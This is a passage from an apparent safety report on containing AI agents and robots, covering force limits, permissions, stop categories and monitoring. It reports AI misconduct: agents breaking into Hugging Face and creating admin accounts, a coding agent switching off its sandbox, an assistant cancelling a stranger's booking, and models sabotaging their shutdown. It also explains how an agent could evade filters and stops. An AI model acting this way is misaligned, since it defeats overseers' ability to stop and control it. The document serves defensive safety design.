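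The force and pressure limits are less exact than they look. DGUV took the force limits from a survey of 180 publications and set them below the level that causes even minor injury. The pressure limits come from tests on 100 people, who reported when pressure turned into pain. DGUV used the third quartile of the results, so at the limit about three quarters of those people had already begun to feel pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* also found pain starting below the ISO/TS 15066 limits. But the maximum its subjects could bear was above the limits, and very few of those who reached that maximum had even minor bruises. The limits therefore seem to protect people from injury better than from pain. A later research report for DGUV describes the limits as preliminary and proposes replacements based on impact and pinching tests on more than 100 people. In June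 2025, standards bodies began work on a separate standard for the thresholds, listed as DIN's *Collaborative Safety*.

To check a robot against the thresholds, engineers drive it into an instrument with springs and padding that imitate the body region. *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO 10218-2:2025 requires physical measurement and prohibits simulation as a substitute.

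Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured the collision force of a KUKA arm that tightens screws on an engine block. They ran it into a force gauge ten times at each of five speeds. To stay within the clamping limits, the arm could move at 100 mm per second near the hands and chest, 200 near the thighs, and only 50 near the head or lower legs. A trained person can get out of the way of an arm moving at the traditional 250 mm per second, but a collision at that speed would have exceeded the limits for every body region they listed.

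These measurements apply to one tool, one set of movements and one kind of workpiece. DGUV expects engineers to repeat them after a change of program. ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be validated as safe for collaboration. Repeating the measurements is manageable for an arm that does the same job for a year, but a language model may choose a new path and pick up a different object on every run. Testers would probably have to measure the worst case once, with the heaviest load, sharpest tool and highest speed permitted, and then enforce those limits with safety functions. The model could move the arm freely within them, but the measurements would no longer apply if it picked up anything heavier or sharper.

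### How far away a person must be

A robot limited to 50 or 100 mm per second gets little done. Speed and separation monitoring lets it move faster while nobody is near, and slows or stops it so that it can always halt before it reaches a person. To set this up, engineers calculate the smallest safe gap, the protective separation distance. Bricher and Müller give the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

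S_h is how far the person walks while the system reacts and the robot stops. If engineers cannot measure a person's speed, they assume 1.6 metres per second, or 2.0 once the person is within half a metre. S_r is how far the robot travels during the reaction time, and S_s is its braking distance.

C, the intrusion allowance, is how far a hand can get past the sensor before the sensor detects it. For a flat curtain or fan of beams that can detect an object d millimetres wide, C is 8(d − 14) millimetres, so a sensor with 39 mm resolution needs an allowance of 0.2 m. Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

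Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1.0 m/s. A laser scanner and its safety controller react in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop. In the last column, a language model that watches camera images replaces the scanner and takes 2.5 seconds to make each decision. The 2.5 seconds is an assumption, but it matches the faster end of the decision rates that Berman and colleagues measured.

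| Term | Scanner (0.1 s) | Language model (2.5 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel, 1.6 × (reaction + 0.3) | 0.64 m | 4.48 m |
| Robot's travel before braking, 1.0 × reaction | 0.10 m | 2.50 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position uncertainties | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Protective separation distance | 1.19 m | 7.43 m |

Each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 m to the required distance, because the combined speed of the person and the robot is 2.6 m per second. Slowing the robot has a limited effect, because most of the distance comes from the person's own walking. At half the robot's speed and with the same braking force, the model would still give a distance of about 5.8 m.

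Even 7.43 m is too short if a person steps into view just after the camera has taken the picture that the model is processing, because they will not appear in the model's input until the next picture. Bricher and Müller measured their longest delays in this situation, when most of the processing had to run twice. Two full decisions take 5 seconds, which increases the distance to almost 14 m, and few laboratories have that much clear floor around a robot. A language model therefore cannot be used to trigger the stop. It can still be useful earlier, for instance by planning a route away from people or waiting until someone has left, as long as the stop works without it.

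Smaller neural networks that only detect people are much faster. The four that Bricher and Müller tested had maximum delays of 305 to 812 milliseconds, including the time the robot took to slow down. A person can walk 0.49 to 1.30 m in that time. When someone came close, the arm slowed to a speed that met the contact limits and kept working. The screwing job was quickest with the slowest of the four networks, which tells body parts apart. It took 22.8 seconds on average, compared with 27.0 with an ordinary laser scanner and 35.1 when the arm had no sensor and stayed slow throughout. So cameras and neural networks can make a robot more productive around people. But the test involved only one person and one task, and in certain poses the networks did not detect a human body at all. Bricher and Müller don't present the system as certified or ready for use. A faster language model would also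 need to detect people reliably.

The separation distance also depends on the speed limit. The 1.19 m in the example holds only if the arm never exceeds 1.0 m/s. If the agent can command 2.0 m/s, the scanner will still trigger a stop at 1.19 m, but the arm will not stop in time. An agent that can raise the arm's speed above the limit can therefore make the scanner inadequate without tampering with it.

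### Permissions for software agents

The equivalent principle in software is least privilege, which means that a program should have only the access its job requires. For example, the testers of an agent that has to fix a fault in an online shop might list the tools it may use, such as those for reading the code, editing a copy and running the tests, and leave out the one that publishes changes to the live site. As with network connections, such an allowlist is safer than a list of forbidden tools. The testers could also give the agent a login that opens only this project and expires within the hour, cap its spending on computing at £20, and use made-up customer records instead of real ones.

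Short-lived credentials matter because agents, like human intruders, reuse credentials they find. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, reports that a permanent database password and a reusable network key made the damage from the Hugging Face breach much wider. CoSAI recommends issuing a new credential for each task and cancelling it automatically when the task ends. It also recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when its pattern of access looks abnormal. An expiry time limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but not what someone can do with it before it expires, and an agent can delete a database in a second.

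A spending cap is the closest software equivalent to a robot's speed limit, because both set a measurable maximum. Testers can cap each payment, the total for a run, or the number of calls to a paid service. The payment service has to keep the count, because an agent may miscount or misreport its own spending. Testers who cap each payment also need to cap the total, because otherwise an agent can spend any amount through small payments.

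Allowlists usually specify which actions an agent may take, but often not whose resources it may act on. CoSAI describes an assistant, built on Claude, that was helping someone book a gym class and cancelled a stranger's reservation without being told to. A stronger sandbox would have made no difference, because the assistant had legitimate access to the booking system and that system did not check whose reservation it was cancelling. CoSAI's remedy is to tie each permission to who is acting, what the action is, whose resource it affects and under what conditions. For the gym, the permission would be "cancel bookings that belong to this user", and a check outside the agent would apply it to every call. If the agent hands part of its work to another agent, the second should get the same permissions or fewer, and the request should fail if a later system cannot apply the restriction.

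Least privilege limits damage less when the task itself requires dangerous access. An agent that maintains a service must be able to restart it, which means it can also take it down. When Anthropic wrote about containment in May 2026, it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and its developers were more productive as a result. A year earlier, it would have rejected the idea. As agents take on larger jobs, they will need more access, so even well-scoped permissions will allow more damage.

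Permissions also have no common unit. One table of force limits can serve thousands of different robots because people's hands are about equally easy to hurt in any factory. Nobody could draw up a similar table for the command "write", because the same operation can have very different effects. Adding a line to a shopping list is trivial, but adding a line of similar length to a firewall's rules might expose a whole company. Testers can use rough substitutes, such as the number of records affected, the number of people who will receive a message, or whether someone can undo the action. Each helps with some tasks, but testers can't add them together, and they can understate the harm, since an email to one person may contain an entire customer database.

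A software agent can cause harm through actions that are each permitted, because their effects can add up or combine. An agent allowed to delete one file a minute can delete 1,440 in a day, whereas a robot arm that stays below its speed limit is about as safe in its tenth hour as in its first. Permission to read private files and permission to send email may each be reasonable, but an agent with both can leak the files. Engineers can test a robot's limits more or less one at a time, but someone has to review an agent's permissions as a set.

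Software agents can also change their limits more easily than factory robots can, because permissions are data in files and databases, and these agents' work is editing data. CoSAI cites a coding agent that got around a list of forbidden programs and then, when its sandbox blocked it, switched the sandbox off to continue its task. CoSAI concludes that the component that checks permissions has to be outside the agent's reach, and that any attempt to change the sandbox's settings should raise an alert.

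### What a slow, gentle arm can still do

Physical limits are set in units that describe only some of the harm a robot can do. OSHA warns that even a harmless-looking robot that can lift only 3 kg can be part of a very dangerous application. Suppose an arm presses on a hand with 140 newtons, the most that the table allows for clamping. Spread over one square centimetre, the pressure is 140 newtons per square centimetre, which is within the limit for every part of the hand. If a short length of knife blade touches only a tenth of a square centimetre, the pressure is 1,400, more than seven times the lowest limit for the hand. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the surface of such a robot. The engineer who designs a factory cell knows what the gripper will hold, but a language model controlling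 a robot in a kitchen decides that for itself. In Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 repeatedly carried a knife to a toddler.

A robot arm can cause harm without force, for example by pouring the wrong chemical into a flask. It can do this while staying far inside every limit on speed, force and position, and its safety controller will detect nothing unusual. A limit that would help is much more like a permission, such as allowing the arm to add only water or buffer solution to that flask. Laboratories can enforce some of these limits physically, which applies the principle of least privilege in a form the agent cannot edit. If the acid is in a locked cabinet and the knives are in another room, no instruction or misjudgement by the model can put them in the gripper.

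### Filters between the command and the motors

A safety function usually responds to an unsafe movement by stopping the robot. Stopping is safe, but an agent that often makes small mistakes would spend most of its time stopped. A safety filter instead corrects the command before it reaches the motors, changing it as little as possible.

One common method uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robot is in a safe state and falls to zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows h to shrink only slowly, and more slowly as the edge gets closer:

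rate of change of h ≥ −γh

Here γ is a constant that sets how quickly the robot may approach. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter sends the one closest to the agent's request.

Suppose a wheeled robot must stay at least 0.3 m from a wall. If d is its distance from the wall, then h = d − 0.3, and with γ at 1 per second the condition limits its speed towards the wall to d − 0.3 metres per second. At 1.3 m the robot may approach at 1 m/s. At 0.5 m the limit is 0.2 m/s, so if the model commands 0.8 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.2. At 0.3 m the robot may not move any closer, but it can still back away or turn. The guarantee holds only if the distance reading is right, the wall stays where it is, and the robot can slow down as quickly as the filter requires. People are harder to allow for than walls because they move.

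In an older design called Simplex, an advanced but unproven controller normally drives the machine, and a simple, thoroughly verified controller can override it. The simple controller has to take over while it can still recover, so engineers must work out in advance how close to danger the machine can get before the switch. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites Simplex as a forerunner of its own approach.

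Wang and colleagues built a modest filter of this kind into Thea, where it can shorten or block a movement. They put any rule they would never trust the model to follow into code that runs before the tool. The whole loop also halts when repeated failures reach a limit. But the filter covers only the robot's base movements. Wang and colleagues list force limits and safety around people as unsolved, and a factory robot would have rated safety functions for those hazards.

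Qin and colleagues filter actions at a higher level, using a policy layer separate from the agent. It checks each proposed action against written rules, which can differ between a simulation, an empty laboratory and a room with people in it. Over 1,000 simulated trials, the layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and other systems with a comparable check beforehand did equally well. When conditions made an already approved action unsafe partway through, it still continued in 22.2% of cases, down from 100% without the layer. Nobody would accept a gate switch that failed about once in 26 times, so a policy layer is useful as an extra check but should not replace the limits in the safety controller.

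An agent can get around any of these filters if it has another route to the motors. In Thea, the model can act only through tools, and every tool call passes through the checks. A coding agent with a command line on the robot's own computer might edit the filter's code or send commands directly to the motor controllers. Putting the filter on a separate computer would prevent this if only that computer were connected to the motors.

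### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS) puts limits in a device's driver, the software that translates between a computer and the hardware. The standard grew out of a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia. Anthropic released it to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it also works with other companies' models.

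To set up a device, the user describes it in ordinary language, either alone or by answering an agent's questions. The description can include facts that were previously in a paper manual or in someone's head, such as the weight of a robot arm. From this description, the driver produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. An agent new to the device reads the file and then uses simple commands such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). A robot's manufacturer can use the file to limit the speeds and angles at which an AI system may move a heavy arm, according to TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

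Limits in the device driver solve part of the problem with permissions, because a "write" to a heater includes a temperature that the driver can check. If the limit is 60 °C, the driver should refuse a command for 95 °C no matter which model sent it or why. The agent can also put a series of driver commands into a program and let the devices run it faster than the model can reason. Anthropic watched Claude adjust a laser, check the effect through a camera, and repeat this until it understood how the beam moved. Claude then wrote a script that aligns the laser in one step. Since such scripts are made of driver commands, the driver's limits should apply to them as well, even when they run too fast for any model to supervise.

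The early results are good. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran experiments on how cells or molecules respond to different doses about three times faster than before, with an agent coordinating a robot arm, a liquid handler, a plate reader and cameras across three computers with incompatible interfaces. Anthropic says connecting a laboratory's equipment now takes hours or minutes instead of weeks or months. These results measure usefulness, but they don't show whether the driver would have stopped a dangerous command. Anthropic plans to develop further safety evaluations with its partners during the preview, before it makes the standard open source.

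Anthropic also acknowledges that the standard does not yet work with devices that have no programming interface, and that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight because Claude learned about the physical world from text and images. At the drug company Genentech, Claude attributed errors in a protein measurement to software bugs, and researchers had to point out that the samples were foaming. No limit in a driver would have caught this mistake, since every command was presumably within range. Limits on single devices can also miss dangerous combinations. Heating a beaker to 60 °C is harmless if it holds water but would boil acetone, and the heater's driver has no information about the contents unless someone supplies it.

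Whether an agent could rewrite its limits depends on each laboratory's setup. Letting an agent interview the user is convenient, but the agent may then help draft limits that will later bind it or another agent. A scientist in a hurry might approve a range that is too wide. Anthropic's announcement does not explain who can change the limits afterwards. An agent with a command line on the same computer might be able to edit them, or bypass the driver by using the manufacturer's original interface. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* adds that organisations will have to work out how to verify which agent is giving the commands and restrict what it may do.

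Under DGUV's rule, an MHS speed limit would not count in a contact measurement unless someone had engineered and rated it as a safety function. A careful laboratory would therefore have a person approve the limits and store them where the agent can read them but not change them. It would also keep the arm's own safety controller active, with limits at least as strict as those in the driver.

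## Stopping: emergency stops for machines and shutdown for software

Testers also need a way to stop an agent, because they can set a limit wrongly and the agent can do harm that no limit covers. A factory arm stops in a fraction of a second, and anyone nearby can see that it has. A humanoid is harder to stop because it falls over when its motors lose power. Software agents can take much longer to stop than either. In July 2026, OpenAI was still finding versions of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in nine days after it began shutting them down.

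### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. They differ in when, if ever, the motors lose power.

| Category | What the controller does | Motor power afterwards | Allowed when someone is in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the power at once | Off | Yes |
| 1 | Brakes the machine, then cuts the power | Off | Yes |
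| 2 | Brakes the machine and keeps the power on | On | No |

In a category 0 stop, the controller opens a switch, and no program has to work after that. But friction, gravity and the brakes then determine how the machine comes to rest. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area while a machine is still coasting.

In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the machine down before they lose power, so a heavy machine that would otherwise coast stops sooner. Schneider Electric points out, however, that the braking itself is not safety-rated. If the fault that made the stop necessary is in the control system, the braking may fail too. Engineers can guard against this with a timer in the safety controller, which cuts the power after a fixed delay whether or not the machine has slowed. With a delay of half a second, an arm moving at 1 metre per second that fails to brake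 travels another half metre before the power is cut, and the engineers have to leave room for that.

After a category 2 stop, the motors stay powered and hold the machine in place. According to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, the robot stays on its planned path, so it can resume quickly. But powered motors can move again if something goes wrong. *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, therefore rules out category 2 for stops in dangerous situations.

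### Emergency stops, protective stops and resets

One person's action must be enough to start an emergency stop, according to Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function*. A protective stop starts automatically, for example when a light curtain detects someone. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, in ABB's IRC5 robot controller manual, lists separate inputs for the two. One of the protective inputs works only while the robot is running automatically, so a technician can still go in and teach the robot by hand.

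Protective stops are part of normal work and may happen many times a day. The emergency stop is for dangers that the sensors miss. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes it as a backup, not a primary way to reduce risk. It depends on a person reacting in time, and if an operator takes two seconds to notice a problem and reach the button, an arm moving at 1 m/s has already travelled two metres.

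How quickly a machine stops also depends on the route the signal takes. For one robot arm, Standard Bots' *Safety* gives a response time of 50 milliseconds for a wired emergency stop and 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the network, for a stop button on a tablet or in a browser. At 1 m/s, the arm moves 5 cm in the first case and a metre in the second. An on-screen button is a useful extra, but people standing next to the arm should not have to rely on it.

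As with the gate of a robot cell, releasing the emergency stop button must not restart the robot. On the Sawyer arm from Rethink Robotics, someone has to reset the robot after releasing the button, and then enable the motors separately.

Restarting needs extra care when a language model drives the robot. The room may have changed since the model sent its last commands, because people have come in and may have moved objects. The harness should therefore discard any unfinished command, give the model new observations and wait for a person to start the task again. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* similarly recommends that programs controlling Spot, the company's four-legged robot, send short-lived commands and keep repeating them, so that the robot stops if the program fails.

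### When "off" is not a safe state

A safe state is one in which a system can do no further harm. For an arm bolted to the floor, that usually means power off and brakes on. The exceptions mostly involve what the arm is holding or pressing on. A gripper that needs power to hold an object will drop it when the power is cut. Engineers can use a spring to keep the gripper closed, but the spring will also keep it closed on someone's hand. Brakes can likewise keep a person pinned against a table, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes without switching the robot back on.

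A chemical reaction that produces its own heat continues after a laboratory's equipment loses power. It may speed up, because the cooling pump and the stirrer have stopped. Process engineers deal with this by choosing a fail position for every valve, the position a spring moves it to when the power fails. A cooling water valve normally fails open, and a valve that adds a reactive chemical normally fails closed.

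A database can group several changes into a transaction and undo them all if something interrupts the transaction. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that physical actions do not work like this, and that stopping one midway can create new risks. Gill-Lakhowal wants engineers to approve an exit state for each action in advance. The right exit depends on the reason for stopping. If a tester ends an experiment while a robot arm is carrying an open flask and nothing is wrong, the arm should put the flask down before it stops. If a person reaches into the arm's path, it should stop at once, even if the flask might spill.

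Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing the exits by withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random moments and comparing what it does with the plan. Testers should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator. This is a good test for robots run by language models, because a model may stop in places no engineer thought of. A laboratory that lets a model invent its own procedures can't write an exit for every step, but it can at least write one for every device, such as "heater off, stirrer on", and have the device's own controller carry it out.

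### Robots that fall over

Cutting the power to Spot's motors makes the robot drop. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* therefore lets programs either cut the power immediately or have the robot try to stop and sit down first. Stopping this way takes time and space. For another four-legged robot, Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground, and more on a slope.

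Nathan Bivans, the technology chief of the safety supplier FORT Robotics, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that a category 0 stop of a humanoid robot can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it, because the robot cannot catch itself without power. The example is a robot weighing 150 pounds (68 kg). If its centre of mass drops by 0.75 m, the fall releases about 500 joules, as much as a 5 kg weight dropped from ten metres.

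Agility Robotics developed the emergency stop for its humanoid robot, Digit, in stages. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third-generation robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over whenever the two lost contact. The next version had an onboard safety controller and made a category 1 stop if communication failed. In such a stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility still kept its robots behind barriers.

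In September 2026, the company unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work without those barriers. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come*, quotes Agility's own description of a robot that responds to people by "avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". A seated robot is low and stable, so its controller can cut the power without causing a fall. A robot that stops while standing has to keep its motors on, much as in a category 2 stop. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) adds that humanoids with legs are still less predictable than similar robots on wheels and pose a bigger risk to people nearby.

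Bivans would go further and use full stops much less. The robot would judge the situation and slow down, change course or pause, and a controller for the whole site would give it permission to enter each area. The point about falling is sound, and this approach would work well for avoiding unnecessary stops. But stopping a dangerous robot would then depend on more software and more network connections, so a tester would still want a much simpler stop as a backup.

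### ISO 25785-1

ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, that will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have wheels or any number of legs. According to ISO's original proposal, they need their own standard because of the gap in ISO 10218, because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and because the one for service robots does not apply to industrial sites.

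Work on the standard started in July 2025 with a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), so publication is likely in 2028 at the earliest. By June 2026, ISO had begun consulting on a committee draft. Once the committee agrees, at least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve the next draft, and ISO (2026) requires the same majority in the final vote.

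The draft excludes homes and places open to the public, robots whose travel an operator fully controls, and the hazards of dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. The standard would therefore not cover the risk from acid that a humanoid carries across a laboratory. A separate part 2 is meant to cover how to install balancing robots safely at a particular site.

China may have binding rules first. Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that China's industry ministry is consulting from 3 to 9 December on plans to write mandatory standards for humanoids, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. Until ISO or China finishes its standards, makers of humanoids have to decide for themselves what a safe stop is.

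### What it takes to stop a software agent

An obvious way to stop a software agent is to cut off its access to the model. If the harness stops calling the model, or the company that hosts the model refuses the calls, the agent makes no more decisions. This resembles a category 0 stop, which cuts the power to a machine's actuators but may leave the machine coasting. A command that the agent has already started will keep running, as will a job that it scheduled for midnight or a program that it installed on another computer.

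Testers therefore have to end those processes too, and make sure that nothing restarts them. Many computing clusters treat a stopped program as a crash and restart it automatically, so the process may be running again within seconds unless someone also removes the instruction to run it.

A gentler stop is sometimes better, because an agent stopped halfway through moving customer records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. Testers can give the agent a fixed time to complete or undo the step and then end the process regardless, as in a category 1 stop. They can also pause the virtual machine, which preserves its memory for investigators. But a paused virtual machine, like a motor that still has power, can resume, with any credentials it holds.

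Revoking credentials means cancelling every password, key and login session the agent could have used. Cancelling only those that testers gave it at the start may not be enough, because the agent may have found other credentials or created its own accounts. Testers must also replace any key that can create new credentials, or the agent may soon use it to replace a cancelled account.

After shutting down a software agent, testers have to look for other copies. The same model may be running in another test, or under another name after further training. Testers can count physical robots, but to find copies of software they depend on records of what is running where, and those records may be incomplete.

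The hardest part is undoing changes the agent has made elsewhere. Testers can delete files and accounts on their own systems, but they need the owners' help to do so on other systems. They can't undo some changes at all, such as the publication of private data.

### OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026

OpenAI had to do all of this after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It received an alert on 19 July and began a staged shutdown the next day.

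| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Ended six groups of containers and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by models. Disabled 311 repositories used for messages between agents. Blocked the evaluation from running and began cutting off network access |
| By 23 July | Reported all workloads using the family of research models shut down, and locked the models' weights |
| 25 July | Halted training and inference for the main research model and models derived from it |
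| 29 July | Shut down one more checkpoint from the family, which it had found after the others |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights. The last checkpoint had little traffic, which may be why it took longer to find. The 23 July entry can be compared with a robot at rest. Staff reported that everything had stopped, but six days later they found that it had not. The nine days suggest that OpenAI's list of running models was incomplete. They don't measure how fast OpenAI can end a process, because shutting down a whole family of models is a much bigger job than stopping one run.

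Stopping the agents also did not remove what they had left behind. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage. A signing key lets its holder produce logins that a service will accept as genuine. The new agents used it to regain administrator access, although they had taken no part in the original break-in. OpenAI eventually removed the service from this environment and began rebuilding the affected cluster from scratch, which is slower than deleting suspicious files but does not require anyone to find them all.

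Other organisations had to do part of the work. Agents had started programs on Hugging Face's own servers, where OpenAI could not end them directly. When OpenAI made contact on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials during its own response. OpenAI also had to preserve and then remove files that agents had stored in an account at another company. The preserved files included stolen credentials that helped to connect the two companies' investigations.

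OpenAI was more careful about restarting than it had been earlier in July. It now reviews each workload separately before letting it run again, and even lower-risk cybersecurity tests did not restart automatically. This approach is close to the reset rule for a robot cell.

### When the agent interferes with the stop

This section has so far assumed that the agent is indifferent to being stopped. In 2026, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reported that a language model driving a robot dog sometimes prevented its own shutdown after seeing a person press the shutdown button. This happened in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Ten trials are too few to tell whether the physical rate is lower than the simulated one.

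Researchers disagree about why models resist shutdown, an argument that began with earlier software tests by Palisade. Each model was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that asking for the next one would shut it down. Some sabotaged the shutdown and carried on. Google DeepMind researchers rebuilt the test and, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, attributed the sabotage to the instructions, which told the model to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown but not which mattered more.

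The experiment varied the instructions given to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials of each version. A trial counted as compliant only if the model went straight to the step that would shut it down, so even looking around first counted as a failure.

| What the model was told | Trials in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must comply | 84% |
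| Accepting shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time with the clearest instructions, in 500 trials each. All three models complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems. If they had a strong drive to survive, the threat of replacement should have made them resist, but they did not. Google DeepMind concludes that the test is poor evidence for such a drive, without ruling one out, and does not claim that its wording would work elsewhere. Even in this test, 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

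Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but did not end it. When the Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the test, that wording worked less well than the team's own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), a later Palisade paper, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. The models the paper names, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, are no longer the newest, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

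A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that ambiguity is the wrong explanation, because almost any task is easier to finish if the agent keeps running. A capable agent therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown whether or not it cares about survival. A clear instruction can outweigh that reason in one case but does not remove it. One of the researchers replied that explaining the results requires only a narrow version of this reasoning, in which the model resists shutdown because stopping would keep it from finishing that particular task.

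Both sides can accept most of the data. Their disagreement matters less for containment than it seems to, since a shutdown that fails because the model misunderstood its orders has still failed. Google DeepMind also found that in 89% of the failures after an advance warning, the model considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. This is good reason to doubt that it feared for its existence, but an agent in a real test might make the same mistake about a real shutdown. Clear instructions take little effort and plainly help, so testers should use them, along with a stop that works even if the model ignores them.

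### Keeping the stop out of reach

The stop must therefore run on hardware or accounts that the agent cannot write to. Palisade's robot dog broke this rule because software handled the button press and the model could change that software. Pressing a hard-wired emergency stop opens a circuit and cuts power to the motors, even if the agent has rewritten every file on the robot's computer.

The robot Spot has both a physical and a software emergency stop. DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* describes a button at the rear that cuts motor power, and Boston Dynamics describes the software stop. The software stop requires one or more outside devices to keep checking in with the robot. If one fails to check in on time, the motors lose power. Each check-in must answer a new challenge from the robot, so replaying an old one doesn't work.

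The heartbeat protects well against a crashed laptop or a lost connection. But it shows only that a program is responding, and an agent that controls the laptop may also control that program. A tester should have the check-ins come from a separate device held by a person, and make sure that the agent's login cannot change the stop's settings or reset the stop. On some robots a reset is a typed command, so an agent with a command line could issue it.

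A person has to walk up to a moving robot to press the physical button. A wireless button avoids that, but the robot then has to stop whenever the radio link fails, which caused Digit's falls.

For software agents, the equivalent of separate wiring is a separate account, such as one that can switch off the machines and whose credentials never enter the research environment. Testers have to judge this separation by the access an agent could gain, as well as the access they gave it. OpenAI had not given its agents administrator accounts, but responders found 22 such accounts that models had created. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. If the only stop had been a program on that cluster, the agents could have changed it.

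Legged robots are the hardest case for the rule because they need working software to sit down safely. If the language model can rewrite the balance controller, nobody can be sure that the robot will sit. A hard-wired timer can still guarantee that the power is cut, after giving the controller, say, two seconds to lower the robot. In the worst case, the robot moves for two more seconds and then falls. An overhead frame removes most of the danger from the fall.

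## Monitoring: sensors, automated reviewers and human supervisors

An emergency stop helps only if someone notices in time that the agent needs stopping. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had been on the internet for eleven days before the alert that led to their shutdown, so even an instant stop would have come too late. People share the work of monitoring with runtime monitors, which are programs or models that check an agent's actions as they happen and can block them or alert a person.

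### Before, during and after an action

A monitor can check an action before, during or after it happens. For a software agent, the harness can hold each tool call while another program or model reads it. During the action, a monitor can watch for effects such as unusual network traffic. Afterwards, reviewers can read the transcript, the stored record of what the model read, wrote and did. With a robot, the harness can check a planned movement, sensors can detect a person or a collision during it, and engineers can review the video later.

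How early the check has to come depends on how soon the harm becomes permanent. A monitor prevents the harm only if

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time until nobody can undo the effects.

When an agent edits a copy of some code, testers have practically unlimited time to catch a bad change, because they can still restore the old version a week later. Reviewing the transcript afterwards is therefore good enough. It is also more efficient than live monitoring, because it doesn't slow the agent down and one reviewer can work through many runs together.

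An arm moving at 1 metre per second reaches a hand 20 cm away in 0.2 seconds. A language model is too slow to intervene in that time, so it has to run its checks before the arm starts to move. Reviewing the video afterwards can't prevent an injury during that run, but it may reveal near misses that engineers can prevent on the next one.

Some digital actions leave as little time to intervene as a robot arm's movements do. Testers could therefore sort an agent's tools by whether anyone can undo their effects, hold only the irreversible calls for checking, and review the others later.

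### Blocking a tool call before it runs

Before the incidents of 2026, Anthropic monitored some of its high-risk evaluations live, but mostly it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the runs had ended. In August it added a classifier, a program that flags when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier then blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

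A monitor is much more effective if its first flag ends the task than if it only blocks the flagged action. Suppose a monitor catches only 7% of harmful actions. If the first flag ends the task, an attack that takes 50 harmful actions gets through with a probability of 0.93^50, or about 3%. If the monitor only blocks the flagged action, the agent can try again, and 93% of the harmful actions still go ahead. The 3% figure assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. In practice they often share a cause, such as a cover story that makes every step look legitimate, so the true figure would be higher.

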